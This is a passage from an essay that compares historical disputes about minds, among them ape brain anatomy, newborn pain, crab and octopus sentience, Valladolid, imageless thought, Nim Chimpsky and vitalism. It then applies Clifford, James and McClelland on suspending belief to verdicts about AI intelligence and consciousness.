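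Letters cited in *Bobbing Angels* show that by April 1861 Huxley was disgusted enough to want to end the controversy, but Owen repeated his claims that year and again in 1862. Owen also suggested that the dispute was about interpretation, and that only humans have a hippocampus minor "as defined in human anatomy". If he meant that the ridge counts as a hippocampus minor only in humans, the claim was true by definition and gave no information about apes. Huxley replied that no choice of terms would change the facts, and offered to demonstrate the structures "on the first monkey that comes to hand."

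In October 1862 Huxley wrote that not a single anatomist had supported Owen. Twelve years later, in *Notes on the Resemblances and Differences in the Structure and the Development of the Brain*, he said that the presence of the three structures in apes was as secure as any fact in comparative anatomy. By then, anatomists' arguments about ape and human brains had moved on to the surface folds and the order in which they form before birth.

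The dispute lasted about six years and did little harm outside anatomy, apart from damaging Owen's reputation. Huxley complained that it brought no honour to British science, but Lyell thought that so much original research would make it memorable. Lyell had the better case, since anatomists learned a great deal about primate brains while proving Owen wrong.

The dissections refuted a claim about anatomy, but they could not show how apes think. Huxley admitted that nobody knew what the hippocampus minor did, so finding one in a chimpanzee did not show what the animal could understand. He also accepted that humans are vastly more intelligent than apes and have much heavier brains. By his figures, a healthy adult human brain weighs at least about 31 ounces, and the heaviest gorilla brain about 20.

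Huxley denied only that a huge difference in intelligence requires a huge difference in brain structure. He pointed out that a hair in the balance wheel may be the only difference between a watch that keeps good time and one that does not run at all. This is a good argument against inferring structure from ability. It is equally good against inferring ability from structure, because two brains that look alike to an anatomist may have very different abilities.

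He also gave the example of a man born unable to speak, who he claimed would show little more intelligence than an orang-utan if confined to the company of others like him. Deaf children in Nicaragua disproved this in the 1970s and 1980s by creating their own sign language after schools brought them together.

Huxley believed that even the highest human faculties begin to appear in other animals. He rightly presented this as a belief, because dissecting dead apes could not have established it.

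### Operations on newborn babies

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with very little anaesthetic. A baby might receive only nitrous oxide, a weak anaesthetic, and curare, which paralyses the muscles but does not relieve pain. A paralysed baby could not cry or struggle, so the surgeon saw few signs of distress.

Doctors had several reasons for this practice. The psychologist Myrtle McGraw reported in 1941 that some babies showed no obvious reaction to a pinprick in the first days of life. Many doctors thought that a newborn's brain was too immature for pain and that crying was only a reflex. They pointed out that many of a newborn's nerve fibres lack a full coating of myelin, the fatty layer that speeds up signals. Some added that a baby would not remember the operation. Doctors also feared that strong painkillers would stop a baby's breathing or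 lower its blood pressure dangerously.

Most of these reasons were weak. Adults feel pain through fibres that have little or no myelin, as Kanwaljeet Anand and Paul Hickey pointed out in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1987. A patient who forgets an operation may still have suffered during it. The fear about safety was more serious, because premature babies are fragile and opioids can stop them breathing. Doctors needed a trial to learn whether stronger anaesthesia did more harm than good.

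Anand, Wolfgang Sippell and Albert Aynsley-Green published a randomized trial in *The Lancet* in January 1987. They studied sixteen premature babies who needed an operation to close the ductus arteriosus, a blood vessel near the heart that normally closes soon after birth. All the babies received nitrous oxide and curare. Eight of them, chosen at random, also received fentanyl, a strong opioid painkiller, at 10 micrograms per kilogram.

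The babies who did not receive fentanyl had significantly larger changes in blood sugar and in adrenaline, noradrenaline and other stress hormones. On the second and third days after the operation, their urine contained more of a by-product of muscle breakdown. They also had more trouble with their circulation and metabolism. The babies who received fentanyl seemed to recover better.

The trial undercut the best argument for withholding painkillers, which was that babies were safer without them. It did not prove that the babies given no fentanyl had felt pain. A body can release stress hormones during surgery while the patient is unconscious, so a sceptic could accept every measurement and still believe that newborns feel nothing. But doctors no longer had to be certain about pain to have a good reason to prevent the stress response.

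The trial had only sixteen babies, but later results pointed the same way. In 1992 Anand and Hickey reported on 45 newborns who had heart surgery. Four of the 15 who received lighter anaesthesia died, compared with none of the 30 who received deep anaesthesia with another opioid, sufentanil.

Parents also put pressure on the profession. In 1985 surgeons in Washington operated on a premature baby, Jeffrey Lawson. They gave him a drug that paralysed him but no anaesthetic, and he died some weeks later. When his mother, Jill Lawson, found out how the surgeons had treated him, she campaigned to change the practice, and in 1986 the *Washington Post* reported the story.

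In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics stated that doctors could now give newborns anaesthesia with reasonable safety. It advised doctors to use the same medical criteria for withholding anaesthesia as they used for older patients, and not to withhold it just because a baby was young or its brain immature. The statement came 46 years after McGraw's report. Nobody knows how many babies had surgery without adequate pain relief in that time.

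Hospitals were slower to change how they handled minor procedures. In 2008 Ricardo Carbajal and colleagues reported that staff in intensive care units in the Paris region carried out about 79% of painful procedures on newborns, such as drawing blood from the heel, without giving pain relief specifically for the procedure.

Later research made it harder to deny that babies feel pain. In 1997 Anna Taddio and colleagues found that boys circumcised without pain relief reacted more strongly to a vaccination at four to six months than uncircumcised boys did. The circumcision had apparently changed how they responded to pain, even if they could not remember it. In 2015 Sezgi Goksan and colleagues at Oxford scanned the brains of ten babies and ten adults while pressing a sharp-feeling probe against their feet. Of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults, 18 also became active in the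 babies. A doctor who accepts that the adults felt pain now has little reason to deny that the babies did, although a scan does not show what a baby feels.

### Crabs, lobsters and octopuses

In 2021 the British government introduced a bill to make ministers consider how their policies affect the welfare of sentient animals, meaning those that can have feelings such as pain or pleasure. The bill covered only vertebrates, so the government commissioned a review of the evidence on whether two groups of invertebrates are sentient: decapod crustaceans, such as crabs, lobsters, crayfish and prawns, and cephalopod molluscs, such as octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. A team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, drew on more than 300 scientific publications for the review.

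Birch and his colleagues had to separate pain from nociception, the nervous system's detection of injury. A person who touches a hot stove pulls her hand away before she feels anything, so pulling away from harm is weak evidence of pain. The team chose eight criteria, some about the nervous system and some about behaviour, and rated how confident they were that each kind of animal met each one. The table gives their ratings for octopuses and true crabs, the group that includes shore crabs and edible crabs. In the table, "high" includes "very high".

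| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs |
|---|---|---|
| Has receptors that detect harm | High | High |
| Has brain regions that combine information from several senses | High | High |
| Has nerve connections from the receptors to those regions | High | Lower |
| Responds differently to harm after painkillers or similar substances | High | High |
| Weighs the avoidance of harm against a reward | Medium | Lower |
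| Protects or tends an injured part of its body | High | High |
| Learns to avoid harm in ways that go beyond simple habituation | High | High |
| Values painkillers when injured | High | Lower |

Birch and his colleagues called the evidence "very strong" if they had high confidence that an animal met at least seven criteria, "strong" for five or six, and "substantial" for three or four. They rated the evidence very strong for octopuses, strong for true crabs, and substantial for lobsters, crayfish, squid and cuttlefish. They warned that a lower grade often meant only that scientists had studied an animal less.

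Some of the behaviour seen in experiments is hard to explain as a reflex. Robyn Crook injected octopuses with dilute acid, and they then avoided the chamber where this had happened, although they had preferred it before. They also came to prefer a chamber where she had given them a local anaesthetic, which uninjured octopuses did not. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave if they were in a kind of shell they liked less, so they seemed to weigh the shock against the value of the shell.

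Other results are less clear. One group of researchers found that prawns groomed their antennae after contact with acid or alkali, and did so less after a local anaesthetic. Sakshi Puri and Zen Faulkes then tested similar chemicals on crayfish and two other kinds of shrimp and found no sign that the animals detected them as harmful. The species may differ, or one of the studies may be misleading. Ben Diggles, a specialist in the health of aquatic animals, has argued that researchers too readily interpret simple responses in crustaceans as pain.

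A sceptic can also object that none of the criteria proves an animal has feelings. Someone who thinks pain requires a brain like a mammal's will not be persuaded even if an animal meets all eight. Birch and his colleagues did not claim to have proof, but they argued that the evidence was strong enough to justify legal action and recommended that all decapods and cephalopods be treated as sentient in law. Birch later developed a general framework for precaution in such cases.

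The government followed the recommendation in its bill, adding both groups in November 2021. The bill became the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act on 28 April 2022. The Act created a committee that can report on whether ministers have properly considered a policy's effects on animals. A minister must respond to each report within three months.

The 2022 Act did not ban anything, although the review had recommended a ban on boiling these animals alive wherever a more humane method is available. When the government extended the bill, it said there would be no direct effect on shellfish fishing or restaurants. The Act also did not change the Animal Welfare Act 2006, the law against cruelty in England and Wales, which covered only vertebrates.

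Scientific advisers to the European Union recommended protecting both groups in laboratories in 2005, 17 years before British legislators extended even this modest recognition to crabs. How much harm the delay did depends on whether lobsters feel pain, which is still an open question. If they do, people caused a great deal of it in those years by boiling them. If they don't, a duty to stun them would only have cost fishing companies and restaurants money.

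Parliament settled which animals the Act covers, but not which animals can suffer. The Act covers every decapod, including kinds of prawn for which Birch's team found little evidence. It leaves out insects, which the government had not asked the team to review. Later in 2022, Matilda Gibbons and colleagues, including Birch, applied the same eight criteria to insects and found that adult flies and cockroaches met six. That was enough for the evidence to be graded "strong", as it had been for true crabs. A minister may add other invertebrates to the Act by regulation, even if scientists still disagree.

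## Which earlier disputes about minds ended without an answer?

In 1550 the king of Spain asked a panel of judges whether his wars of conquest in the Americas were just. That depended partly on whether the people who lived there could govern themselves, and the judges never gave a joint answer.

### Valladolid

Pope Paul III had already taken the position that Indigenous Americans could reason. In 1537 he declared that they were "truly men" who could understand the Christian faith, and he forbade anyone to enslave them. The New Laws of 1542 then restricted the encomienda, a system that gave Spanish colonists the forced labour of Indigenous communities, and colonists in Peru rebelled. In 1550 Charles I ordered a halt to new conquests until a panel of theologians and lawyers had heard both sides. The panel met in Valladolid that summer and again the following year.

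Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* but had never crossed the Atlantic, defended the wars in a speech of about three hours. Bartolomé de las Casas, a friar and bishop, had spent decades in the Americas and had held Indigenous labourers under the encomienda as a young man. He opposed the wars and took five days to read his case aloud to the judges, who heard from no Indigenous person.

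Sepúlveda gave four reasons for war:

1. The peoples of the Americas could not rule themselves, so they were what Aristotle called natural slaves, and Spaniards should be their masters.
2. Spaniards had a right to stop cannibalism.
3. They also had a right to stop human sacrifice.
4. Conquest would help to spread Christianity.

Las Casas answered the first reason by describing the cities, laws and crafts of the people he had lived among, and said they had quickly learned grammar and logic from Spanish teachers. Sepúlveda had dismissed such evidence in an earlier book, where he wrote that houses and trade proved only that these people were not bears or monkeys. But he did not say what would prove that they could govern themselves, and it is hard to think of better evidence than the capital the Aztecs had run, which was larger than any city in Spain.

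The other three reasons did not depend on anyone's capacity to reason. A judge could have agreed with Las Casas that the peoples of the Americas had this capacity and still have thought Spain should go to war to stop human sacrifice. Las Casas therefore also had to argue that Spaniards should avoid war by any means possible, even though he accepted that sacrifice was wrong. A verdict on the capacities of the peoples of the Americas would have settled only part of what the king had asked.

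The judges argued among themselves and went home. For several years the Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's colonies, pressed them for their opinions. Most apparently wrote one, but only Doctor Anaya's survives. He approved of conquest to spread Christianity and stop certain sins, as long as it was "for the good of the Indians and not for gold." Both Sepúlveda and Las Casas claimed to have won.

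The wars continued without a ruling. Pedro de Valdivia went on fighting in Chile despite the king's order, the Crown allowed new expansion in 1556, and about a decade later Spain began to conquer the Philippines. In 1573 Philip II issued rules that replaced the word "conquest" with "pacification", a smaller change than Las Casas had wanted. The lack of a verdict did little harm to Sepúlveda and the judges, while people in Chile lost their land and often their lives.

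Las Casas was right that the peoples of the Americas could reason, and much of the evidence was available in 1550. The judges never ruled, which shows that an authority can fail to decide a question even when the evidence is good, particularly if powerful people profit from one of the answers.

### Thoughts without pictures

The next dispute was about whether thoughts consist of images and sensations, as many psychologists believed around 1900. On this view, someone who thinks of a dog pictures one faintly or hears the word in her head. Psychologists tested such claims in laboratories by introspection, in which trained observers do a task and then report what went through their minds.

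Psychologists at Oswald Külpe's laboratory in Würzburg began to report exceptions in 1901. Karl Marbe had observers lift two weights and say which was heavier. They could describe the sensations in their hands, but found nothing in their experience that made the answer a judgement. In 1907 Karl Bühler asked harder questions, such as whether thinking can grasp the nature of thought. One observer said yes after remembering an objection Hegel had made to Kant, and reported that he had known exactly what the objection was without any words or pictures. The psychologists concluded that some thoughts have no images in them.

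Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, disagreed. He and his students did similar work and consistently found images and slight bodily sensations. Titchener reported that even the idea of meaning came to him as a picture, the blue-grey tip of a scoop digging into something dark and soft. He thought the Würzburg observers had overlooked faint sensations, or had described what they were thinking about instead of what the thinking was like.

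Külpe and Titchener were on opposite sides, but both had studied under Wilhelm Wundt in Leipzig and both relied on experienced observers. Wundt rejected Bühler's method. He complained that nobody can think hard about a question and watch himself thinking at the same time. He also complained that Bühler could not repeat a trial under the same conditions, because an observer who has already answered a question will not think it through afresh.

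Each laboratory could explain away the other's results. If an observer in Würzburg reported no image, Titchener, at Cornell, could say that the observer had missed one. If an observer at Cornell reported slight muscle tension, a Würzburg psychologist could say that it accompanied the thought without being part of it. Only the observer had access to the experience, so nobody else could check the report.

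In 1913 John Watson used this weakness to argue that psychologists should give up introspection and study behaviour. He observed that when an introspective result failed to repeat, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist would have blamed the apparatus. Külpe had left Würzburg in 1909 and died in 1915. Over the following years most American psychologists took up Watson's programme or something like it and stopped asking whether thoughts could lack images, although neither side had won the dispute.

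Some of the Würzburg work survived because it did not depend on what observers said about their experience. Henry Watt gave people a word and asked them to respond with, for example, a broader category it belonged to or a part of the thing it named. The instruction strongly affected their answers, even when they no longer had it in mind. Anyone can confirm the effect by comparing answers given under different instructions.

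Later psychologists also found indirect ways to study mental images. In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both showed the same object from different angles. People took longer to answer when one object had to be turned further to match the other, as if they were rotating a picture in their heads. Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn then argued for decades about whether the brain stores such images like pictures or like descriptions.

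Introspection has also returned in a more careful form. Russell Hurlburt gives people a beeper that goes off at random and asks what they were experiencing just before it sounded. In his 2008 study with Christopher Heavey, students reported thoughts without words or images in about a fifth of the samples. The students differed widely, which suggests that observers in Würzburg and at Cornell may have differed too. Titchener could still have replied that the students missed faint sensations or images.

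### Could Nim make a sentence?

In the 1950s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki at home and could teach her to say only about four words. Her failure was weak evidence about her capacity for language, because an ape's mouth and throat are badly suited to talking. Signing removes most of this obstacle. *Language Instruction in the Laboratory* explains that apes' hands are well suited to American Sign Language, although a gorilla's thumb seems too short to make the handshape for W.

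In 1966 Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching signs to Washoe, a young chimpanzee in Nevada. She learned more than a hundred. In some tests the person recording her answers could not see the pictures, so he could not have cued her as von Osten had cued Clever Hans, and she still named most of the pictures correctly. Her most famous phrase was "water bird", which she signed when someone pointed out a swan and asked what it was. She may have combined the two words to make a new meaning, a bird that lives on water, or she may have just named the water and then the bird.

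Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, set out to collect better evidence with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky, after the linguist Noam Chomsky. Human families and teachers raised Nim from the age of two weeks and signed to him. They counted a sign as learned only when three people had separately seen him use it unprompted and he had used it unprompted five days in a row. By September 1977 he knew 125 signs.

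Terrace, Petitto and colleagues (1979), in *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?*, analysed more than 19,000 sign combinations made by the chimpanzee Nim. At first the results looked like grammar. Nim put "more" before another sign 974 times and after it 124 times. When he combined "me" or "Nim" with a verb such as "tickle" or "hug", he put the verb first 788 times and second 158 times. To test whether he simply had a habit of signing some words early and others late, the researchers calculated how often each kind of pair would occur if he did. The predictions had almost no correlation with what he signed.

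The longer combinations were less impressive. As children learn to talk, they use more words to say more, so "sit chair" becomes "sit daddy chair". Nim's most frequent pair of signs was "play me", and his most frequent set of three was "play me Nim", where the third sign adds no meaning. His combinations averaged between 1.1 and 1.6 signs throughout the project's last 19 months, although his vocabulary roughly tripled. His longest, a request for an orange, had sixteen signs but repeated the same few.

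Terrace and colleagues then examined three and a half hours of videotape that showed both Nim's signs and his teachers'. They compared Nim with children in the early stages of learning to speak, whose utterances were about as long as his.

| Kind of utterance | Children | Nim |
|---|---|---|
| Follows directly on something an adult has said or signed | 69% | 87% |
| Repeats all or part of it and adds nothing | 18% | 39% |
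| Repeats some of it and adds something new | 21% | 7% |

Nim's 39% is a share of the utterances that followed a teacher's, while the children's 18% is a share of everything they said. As a share of all his utterances, Nim's figure would be about 34%, still nearly double the children's. Children also copied less as they grew, until repetition made up only 2% of what they said, but Nim showed no such steady decline. He signed at the same time as his teacher in about 70% of the utterances examined, usually because he had interrupted.

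Nim's teachers had not noticed how much he depended on them, and neither had visitors who were fluent in sign language. The researchers had even missed clues in the photographs. In one series showing Nim signing "me hug cat", his teacher signs "you" as he signs "me", and "who?" as he signs "cat".

Films of other apes showed a similar pattern. In one film, Washoe made 35 combinations of two or more signs, and each came after a similar utterance or a prompt from her teacher. She signed "baby in my drink" about a doll in a cup after her teacher pointed first to the doll and then to the cup. The film presented the combination as creative, but the teacher had supplied much of the order. Terrace and colleagues admitted that a few films were limited evidence, but assumed that the filmmakers had chosen the apes' best moments.

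"Can an Ape Create a Sentence?" (1979) concluded that apes can learn many symbols but had shown no clear evidence of combining them into sentences. It also said that there was no "single decisive test" for whether a sequence of words is a sentence. A two-year-old's first phrases would not be enough to show grammar either. The evidence that children have grammar comes mostly from what they do next, such as making systematic mistakes as they try out rules.

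The evidence that Nim could not make sentences is strong, but it is weaker evidence about apes in general. Nim had sixty temporary teachers, many of them not fluent in sign language, and staff changes upset him more as he grew older. A child taught this way might also do badly. Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager later found that Nim copied and interrupted much less in relaxed conversation than in drills. This suggests that his training caused some of the copying, but it does not show that he could make a sentence.

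Project Nim ran out of money before the 1979 paper appeared. Terrace sent Nim back to Oklahoma in September 1977 because he could not afford a permanent staff of qualified teachers. Ape-language researchers have often blamed the paper for a loss of grants, but some work continued elsewhere. Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, for example, moved the argument from what apes sign to what they understand.

Her best-known subject was Kanzi, a bonobo who learned to use a keyboard of symbols as an infant while she was trying to teach it to his adoptive mother. In a study published in 1993, Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues gave him 660 spoken requests, many too odd for him to rely on routine, such as putting pine needles in the refrigerator. They gave nearly the same requests to Alia, a two-year-old girl. Kanzi carried out 72% correctly and Alia 66%. In most trials the speaker was out of sight and the other people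 in the room wore headphones so they could not give the answer away. Kanzi carried out 74% of the requests in those trials correctly.

Someone who knows the words "carrot" and "microwave" can often guess what a request means without using grammar. The researchers therefore included pairs of requests that differed only in word order, such as pouring lemonade into cola and pouring cola into lemonade. Kanzi did well on many of these too, but a listener can handle such a pair with the rule that the first thing named goes into the second.

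The linguist Robert Truswell identified a type of sentence for which a rule like that is not enough. To obey "Show me the milk and the doggie", a listener has to treat the milk and the toy dog as a single unit and show both. In a reanalysis published in 2017, Truswell found that Kanzi got only 22% of these requests right, while Alia got 68%. Kanzi's usual mistake was to deal with one object and ignore the other. There were fewer than twenty such sentences, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap is large. This result also gives a much clearer idea of what Kanzi lacked than "he had no language" does.

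Most researchers have stopped trying to teach apes human language and instead study how apes communicate with one another. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls so that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts, and that in some combinations one call changes the meaning of the other. Terrace's focus has also changed, from whether chimpanzees can learn language to how language began. He answered no to the first question in *Why Chimpanzees Can't Learn Language and Only Humans Can* (2019). He now thinks that the origin of language depends on naming, and that Chomsky, who studied grammar, did not explain where words came from.

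### The vital force

Philosophers often use the fate of vitalism, a theory about life, to predict what will happen to questions about minds. Vitalists held that living things differ fundamentally from lifeless ones. *Vitalism* (Bechtel and Richardson 1998) describes several versions of the theory, which attributed the difference to anything from a special fluid or spirit in the body to a kind of organization found only in living things.

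Fermentation seemed to support the idea. Louis Pasteur showed in the nineteenth century that living yeast turns sugar into alcohol, and he believed only living cells could do this. In 1897 Eduard Buchner ground up yeast with sand, pressed out the juice and added sugar. The mixture fermented although it contained no living cells. Chemists later identified the enzymes responsible, and they now understand fermentation as a series of chemical reactions that can be run in a flask.

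In 1891 Hans Driesch shook apart the cells of a two-cell sea urchin embryo, and each grew into a complete, smaller larva. He argued that no machine could do this, since half a clock does not grow into a whole clock, and concluded that something non-physical guided the embryo's growth. This was a good argument by the standards of the time, because nobody could then describe a mechanism with this ability. Biologists later found that each cell carries a full set of genes and that cells signal to their neighbours as they develop, so a cell that has lost its neighbour gets different signals and develops differently.

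The theory of a vital force lost support because biologists could explain its supposed effects one at a time without it. No single experiment disproved it. Driesch had never said in advance what his guiding factor could not do, so he could have fitted almost any result to it. Wolfe (2022) warns in *Vitalism* against treating Driesch's version as typical. Vitalists who claimed only that living things have a distinctive organization had much less to give up.

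Biologists have not agreed on a definition of life either. A virus carries genes and evolves, but it cannot reproduce without a host cell. People who know exactly how a virus reproduces can still disagree about whether to call it alive, and their disagreement does not delay vaccine research.

### Will questions about minds go the same way?

In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness*, Dennett (1996) imagines a vitalist who accepts that biologists will explain reproduction, growth and self-repair, but says that these are the easy problems and that the hard one is life itself. Dennett thinks the vitalist is wrong about what he can imagine, because nothing could do all those things without being alive. Dennett expects the mystery of consciousness to disappear in the same way, once scientists have explained everything that consciousness enables people to do.

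His target was David Chalmers, who had distinguished the easy problems of consciousness from the hard one. The easy problems concern functions, such as telling colours apart or reporting one's thoughts. The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, Chalmers (1995) had already rejected the comparison with vitalism. Vitalists proposed a vital spirit to explain what living things do, so biologists could discard it when they found a better explanation. But experience is itself what people want to explain, not something they proposed in order to explain something else.

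Dennett replied that functions are what make people wonder about consciousness. He listed what impressed him about his own mind, including his forebodings, his fantasies and his ability to weep at the memory of a death, and claimed that if he took away everything these states do, nothing would remain. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, objected that the list left out the feelings themselves. He added that even if every experience needed some function, the experience would not be identical to the function, just as a colour needs a hue but also has a brightness.

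Chalmers also claimed that Dennett had to invent his vitalist, because real vitalists never thought life was something beyond what living things do. Driesch fits this well. He wanted to know how half an embryo could make a whole larva, and an explanation in terms of genes and signals answers that question. Dennett more or less agrees about the history, writing that vitalism "at least … had a project", because vitalists had definite phenomena to explain.

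Chalmers is right that the end of vitalism does not show that the hard problem will disappear. Whether the two cases are alike depends on whether experience is more than a set of functions, which he and Dennett dispute. Dennett's example still shows that people can be wrong when they feel sure that something is left to explain.

The disagreement matters less for intelligence. Reasoning, planning and learning are things a system does, so both Chalmers and Dennett would expect ordinary science to explain them. If researchers could explain how a machine does each of these, someone might still ask whether it was really intelligent, as Dennett's vitalist asks about life. Chalmers could agree with Dennett that this person had made a mistake, unless the person used "intelligent" to mean that the machine had experiences.

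### Sorting the endings

The eight disputes in the table ended in several ways. "Dissolved" means that people stopped needing the disputed idea once they had another explanation for what it was supposed to explain.

| Question | How the dispute ended | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| Could Clever Hans do arithmetic? | Answered by experiment | Whether another horse could learn it |
| Do apes lack a part of the human brain? | Answered by dissection | How apes think |
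| Do newborns feel pain? | Decided by doctors, after a trial | What a newborn feels |
| Do crabs and octopuses feel pain? | Decided by Parliament, for one Act | Whether they do |
| Could the peoples of the Americas govern themselves? | The judges never ruled | Nothing today, but everything the king had asked in 1551 |
| Can thoughts lack images? | Dropped with a discredited method | The question itself |
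| Can apes learn language? | Replaced by narrower questions | How much grammar an ape can follow |
| Is there a vital force? | Dissolved | Whether a virus is alive |

The Valladolid debate does not fit any of the usual categories, because the king gave the question to an authority that failed to decide it. One could also say that the Crown decided it in practice when it allowed new expansion in 1556, but that decision was about territory and left open the question of who could reason.

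Two other cases could also reasonably be sorted differently, which makes three of the eight. A randomized trial did so much to change the treatment of newborns that this case could be listed under experiments, although the trial measured stress, not pain. The dispute over imageless thought could go with ape language, since psychologists eventually returned to mental images with narrower questions.

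The wording of the questions matters even more. The question of whether Nim copied his teachers has an answer that anyone can check against the videotapes. Whether apes can learn language is still unsettled, partly because people disagree about what counts as language. If the table used the narrower question about Nim, he would appear next to Clever Hans as a success for careful observation, and Clever Hans would move down the table if his question were whether horses can think.

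The choice of cases is a further problem. All eight are well known, and all eventually quietened down, at least in their original form. A list like this leaves out disputes that are still going on and obscure ones that ended in some less interesting way. Three more cases give a rough check:

- **Honeybees.** Karl von Frisch claimed that a returning bee's dance tells other bees where to find food. Adrian Wenner and others argued in the 1960s that the bees found it by smell. In 1975 James Gould arranged for bees to misread a dance, and they went where the misread dance directed them. This dispute belongs with the experiments.
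- **Chimpanzees and other minds.** In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees understand that others have thoughts. Researchers now ask separately whether chimpanzees know what others can see, what they want and what they wrongly believe. This belongs with the narrower questions.
- **Fish.** British law has regulated experiments on fish, along with other living vertebrates, since 1876, yet in 2016 the neuroscientist Brian Key was still arguing that they cannot feel pain. A legislature has decided for its own purposes, and scientists are still arguing.

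These cases all fit the existing headings, which is mildly reassuring, but they are famous cases picked by hand. A better test would take every dispute about minds from a long run of scientific journals, including the forgotten ones, and have several people sort them separately. Without a test like that, we can't infer from two experimental answers in eight cases that a dispute about machine intelligence has a one in four chance of being settled by experiment.

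Experiments settled disputes when the two sides expected different observations, such as how many times the horse Clever Hans would tap when nobody present knew the answer. This is nearly true by definition, but people often overlooked it. Sepúlveda, for example, never said what would change his mind, and Titchener could explain away any report of a thought without an image.

People who had to act did so whether or not anyone had answered the question. Surgeons operated on babies, cooks boiled lobsters and Valdivia fought in Chile, and each in effect treated the answer as no. The psychologists who disagreed about imageless thought could leave their question unanswered because nobody needed the answer.

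## When is it reasonable to stop waiting and give a verdict?

Surgeons could not put off every operation on a baby until someone had proved whether babies feel pain. They had to act without proof, but it is a separate question whether they should also have made up their minds. Two nineteenth-century writers gave opposite advice on whether to form a belief in such cases.

### Clifford's ship and James's choices

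In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send an old emigrant ship to sea. The owner doubts that the ship is sound, but an overhaul would be expensive. He reminds himself that it has survived many storms, trusts in Providence, and comes to believe sincerely that it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance. Clifford holds him guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because the evidence gave him no right to his belief. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence."

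One could object that the owner's mistake was sending the ship, since he could have believed she was sound and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have had her inspected, but thinks that nobody who already holds a strong belief can investigate it fairly. Von Osten, for example, still believed in his horse after the experiments. An AI company that tests its own model is in much the same position as the shipowner, because it pays for the tests and profits from the model.

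Clifford's principle applies to denials too. Someone who believes that Astra cannot plan needs evidence for that, just as Huang needed evidence that AGI had arrived. But Clifford thought that people who lacked evidence often had a duty to act on probabilities, partly because people get better evidence by acting and watching what happens.

William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. People want to believe truths and avoid errors, and these aims can conflict. Someone who believes nothing makes no mistakes but misses every truth. James compared Clifford's advice to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

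James allowed people to go beyond the evidence only when it could not settle a question and the choice was living, forced and momentous. A choice is living if both answers seem possible to the person making it. It is forced if they cannot avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because one can stay at home. A choice is momentous if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is hard to reverse, as when someone must decide whether to join an expedition to the North Pole.

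### Does anyone have to give a verdict on a machine?

Someone who read about AGI in September did not have to decide whether Astra was intelligent. James gives "Either call my theory true or call it false" as an example of an avoidable choice, because one can decline to judge the theory.

By contrast, a manager deciding whether Astra should book her staff's flights from Monday can't postpone her choice. Princeton University's guide to the essay *The Will to Believe* explains that a choice between doing something now and not doing it now is always forced, because declining to choose means not doing it. The manager can refuse to say whether Astra can plan, but on Monday either Astra or someone else will book the flights.

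People can be forced to act without being forced to give a verdict on what a machine can do. James thought that belief is measured by action, which would mean that a manager who keeps her booking clerk believes that Astra cannot do the job. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives a counterexample in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). A skater may think the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. His belief has degrees, but he cannot fall in only part way. Similarly, one manager may think there is a 10% chance that Astra can plan and another a 70% chance, and both may keep their clerks.

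Few of these choices are momentous in James's sense. James calls a choice trivial if it can be reversed, and a firm that rents a model for a month can stop using it. The choice becomes more serious if the firm dismisses the only people who know how to do the work. For some people, whether to call a system intelligent is not a living choice. Feser, for example, thinks no evidence could show that a computer is intelligent.

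James's argument is strongest when believing something helps to make it true. Someone who assumes that a new acquaintance likes him will probably be friendly, which makes the acquaintance more likely to like him. Believing that a machine is intelligent does not make it more intelligent. People who avoided asking ELIZA confusing questions made it look more capable but did not improve the program.

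Some people have to give verdicts as part of their job. James observed that law courts must decide on the best evidence available, whereas scientists can usually wait. The panel that was to verify AGI for Microsoft and OpenAI would have had to decide as a court does, on the evidence it had.

### The case for suspending judgement

The philosopher Tom McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, gives a strong recent defence of suspending judgement. He starts from evidentialism, the view that people should base their beliefs on evidence. Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, describes Clifford's principle as a moralized version of the same view. McClelland argues:

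1. Any answer to whether an AI could be conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence.
2. Scientists have learned what they know about consciousness by studying living things.
3. When they try to apply this knowledge to AI, they hit an "epistemic wall", because it does not show whether a machine could be conscious too.
4. So the only justified position is agnosticism.

To illustrate the third step, suppose scientists found that every conscious animal has a certain pattern of brain activity. All these animals are also made of living cells, so if a computer showed the same pattern, nobody could tell from the animals whether the pattern was enough for consciousness or whether living cells were needed too. People who think the right software is sufficient and people who think consciousness requires biology would both be going beyond the evidence.

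McClelland thinks the evidence does not justify any level of confidence either way about artificial consciousness, which is a stronger position than saying that the chances are even. He is still willing to give a verdict on particular systems, and denies that current language models are conscious. In SciTechDaily's *We May Never Know if AI Is Conscious, Says Cambridge Philosopher*, he says that testing prawns for consciousness is hard, but far less hard than testing AI. People have had their chatbots write to him, pleading that they are conscious. He told the University of Cambridge that it would be a big mistake to treat "what's effectively a toaster" as conscious while people harm actual conscious beings on a huge scale.

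McClelland also considers the objection that people are forced to choose how to treat AI. An agnostic can reply that people can choose how to act without settling what they believe. A laboratory does not have to believe that a machine can suffer to decide against an experiment that might make it suffer.

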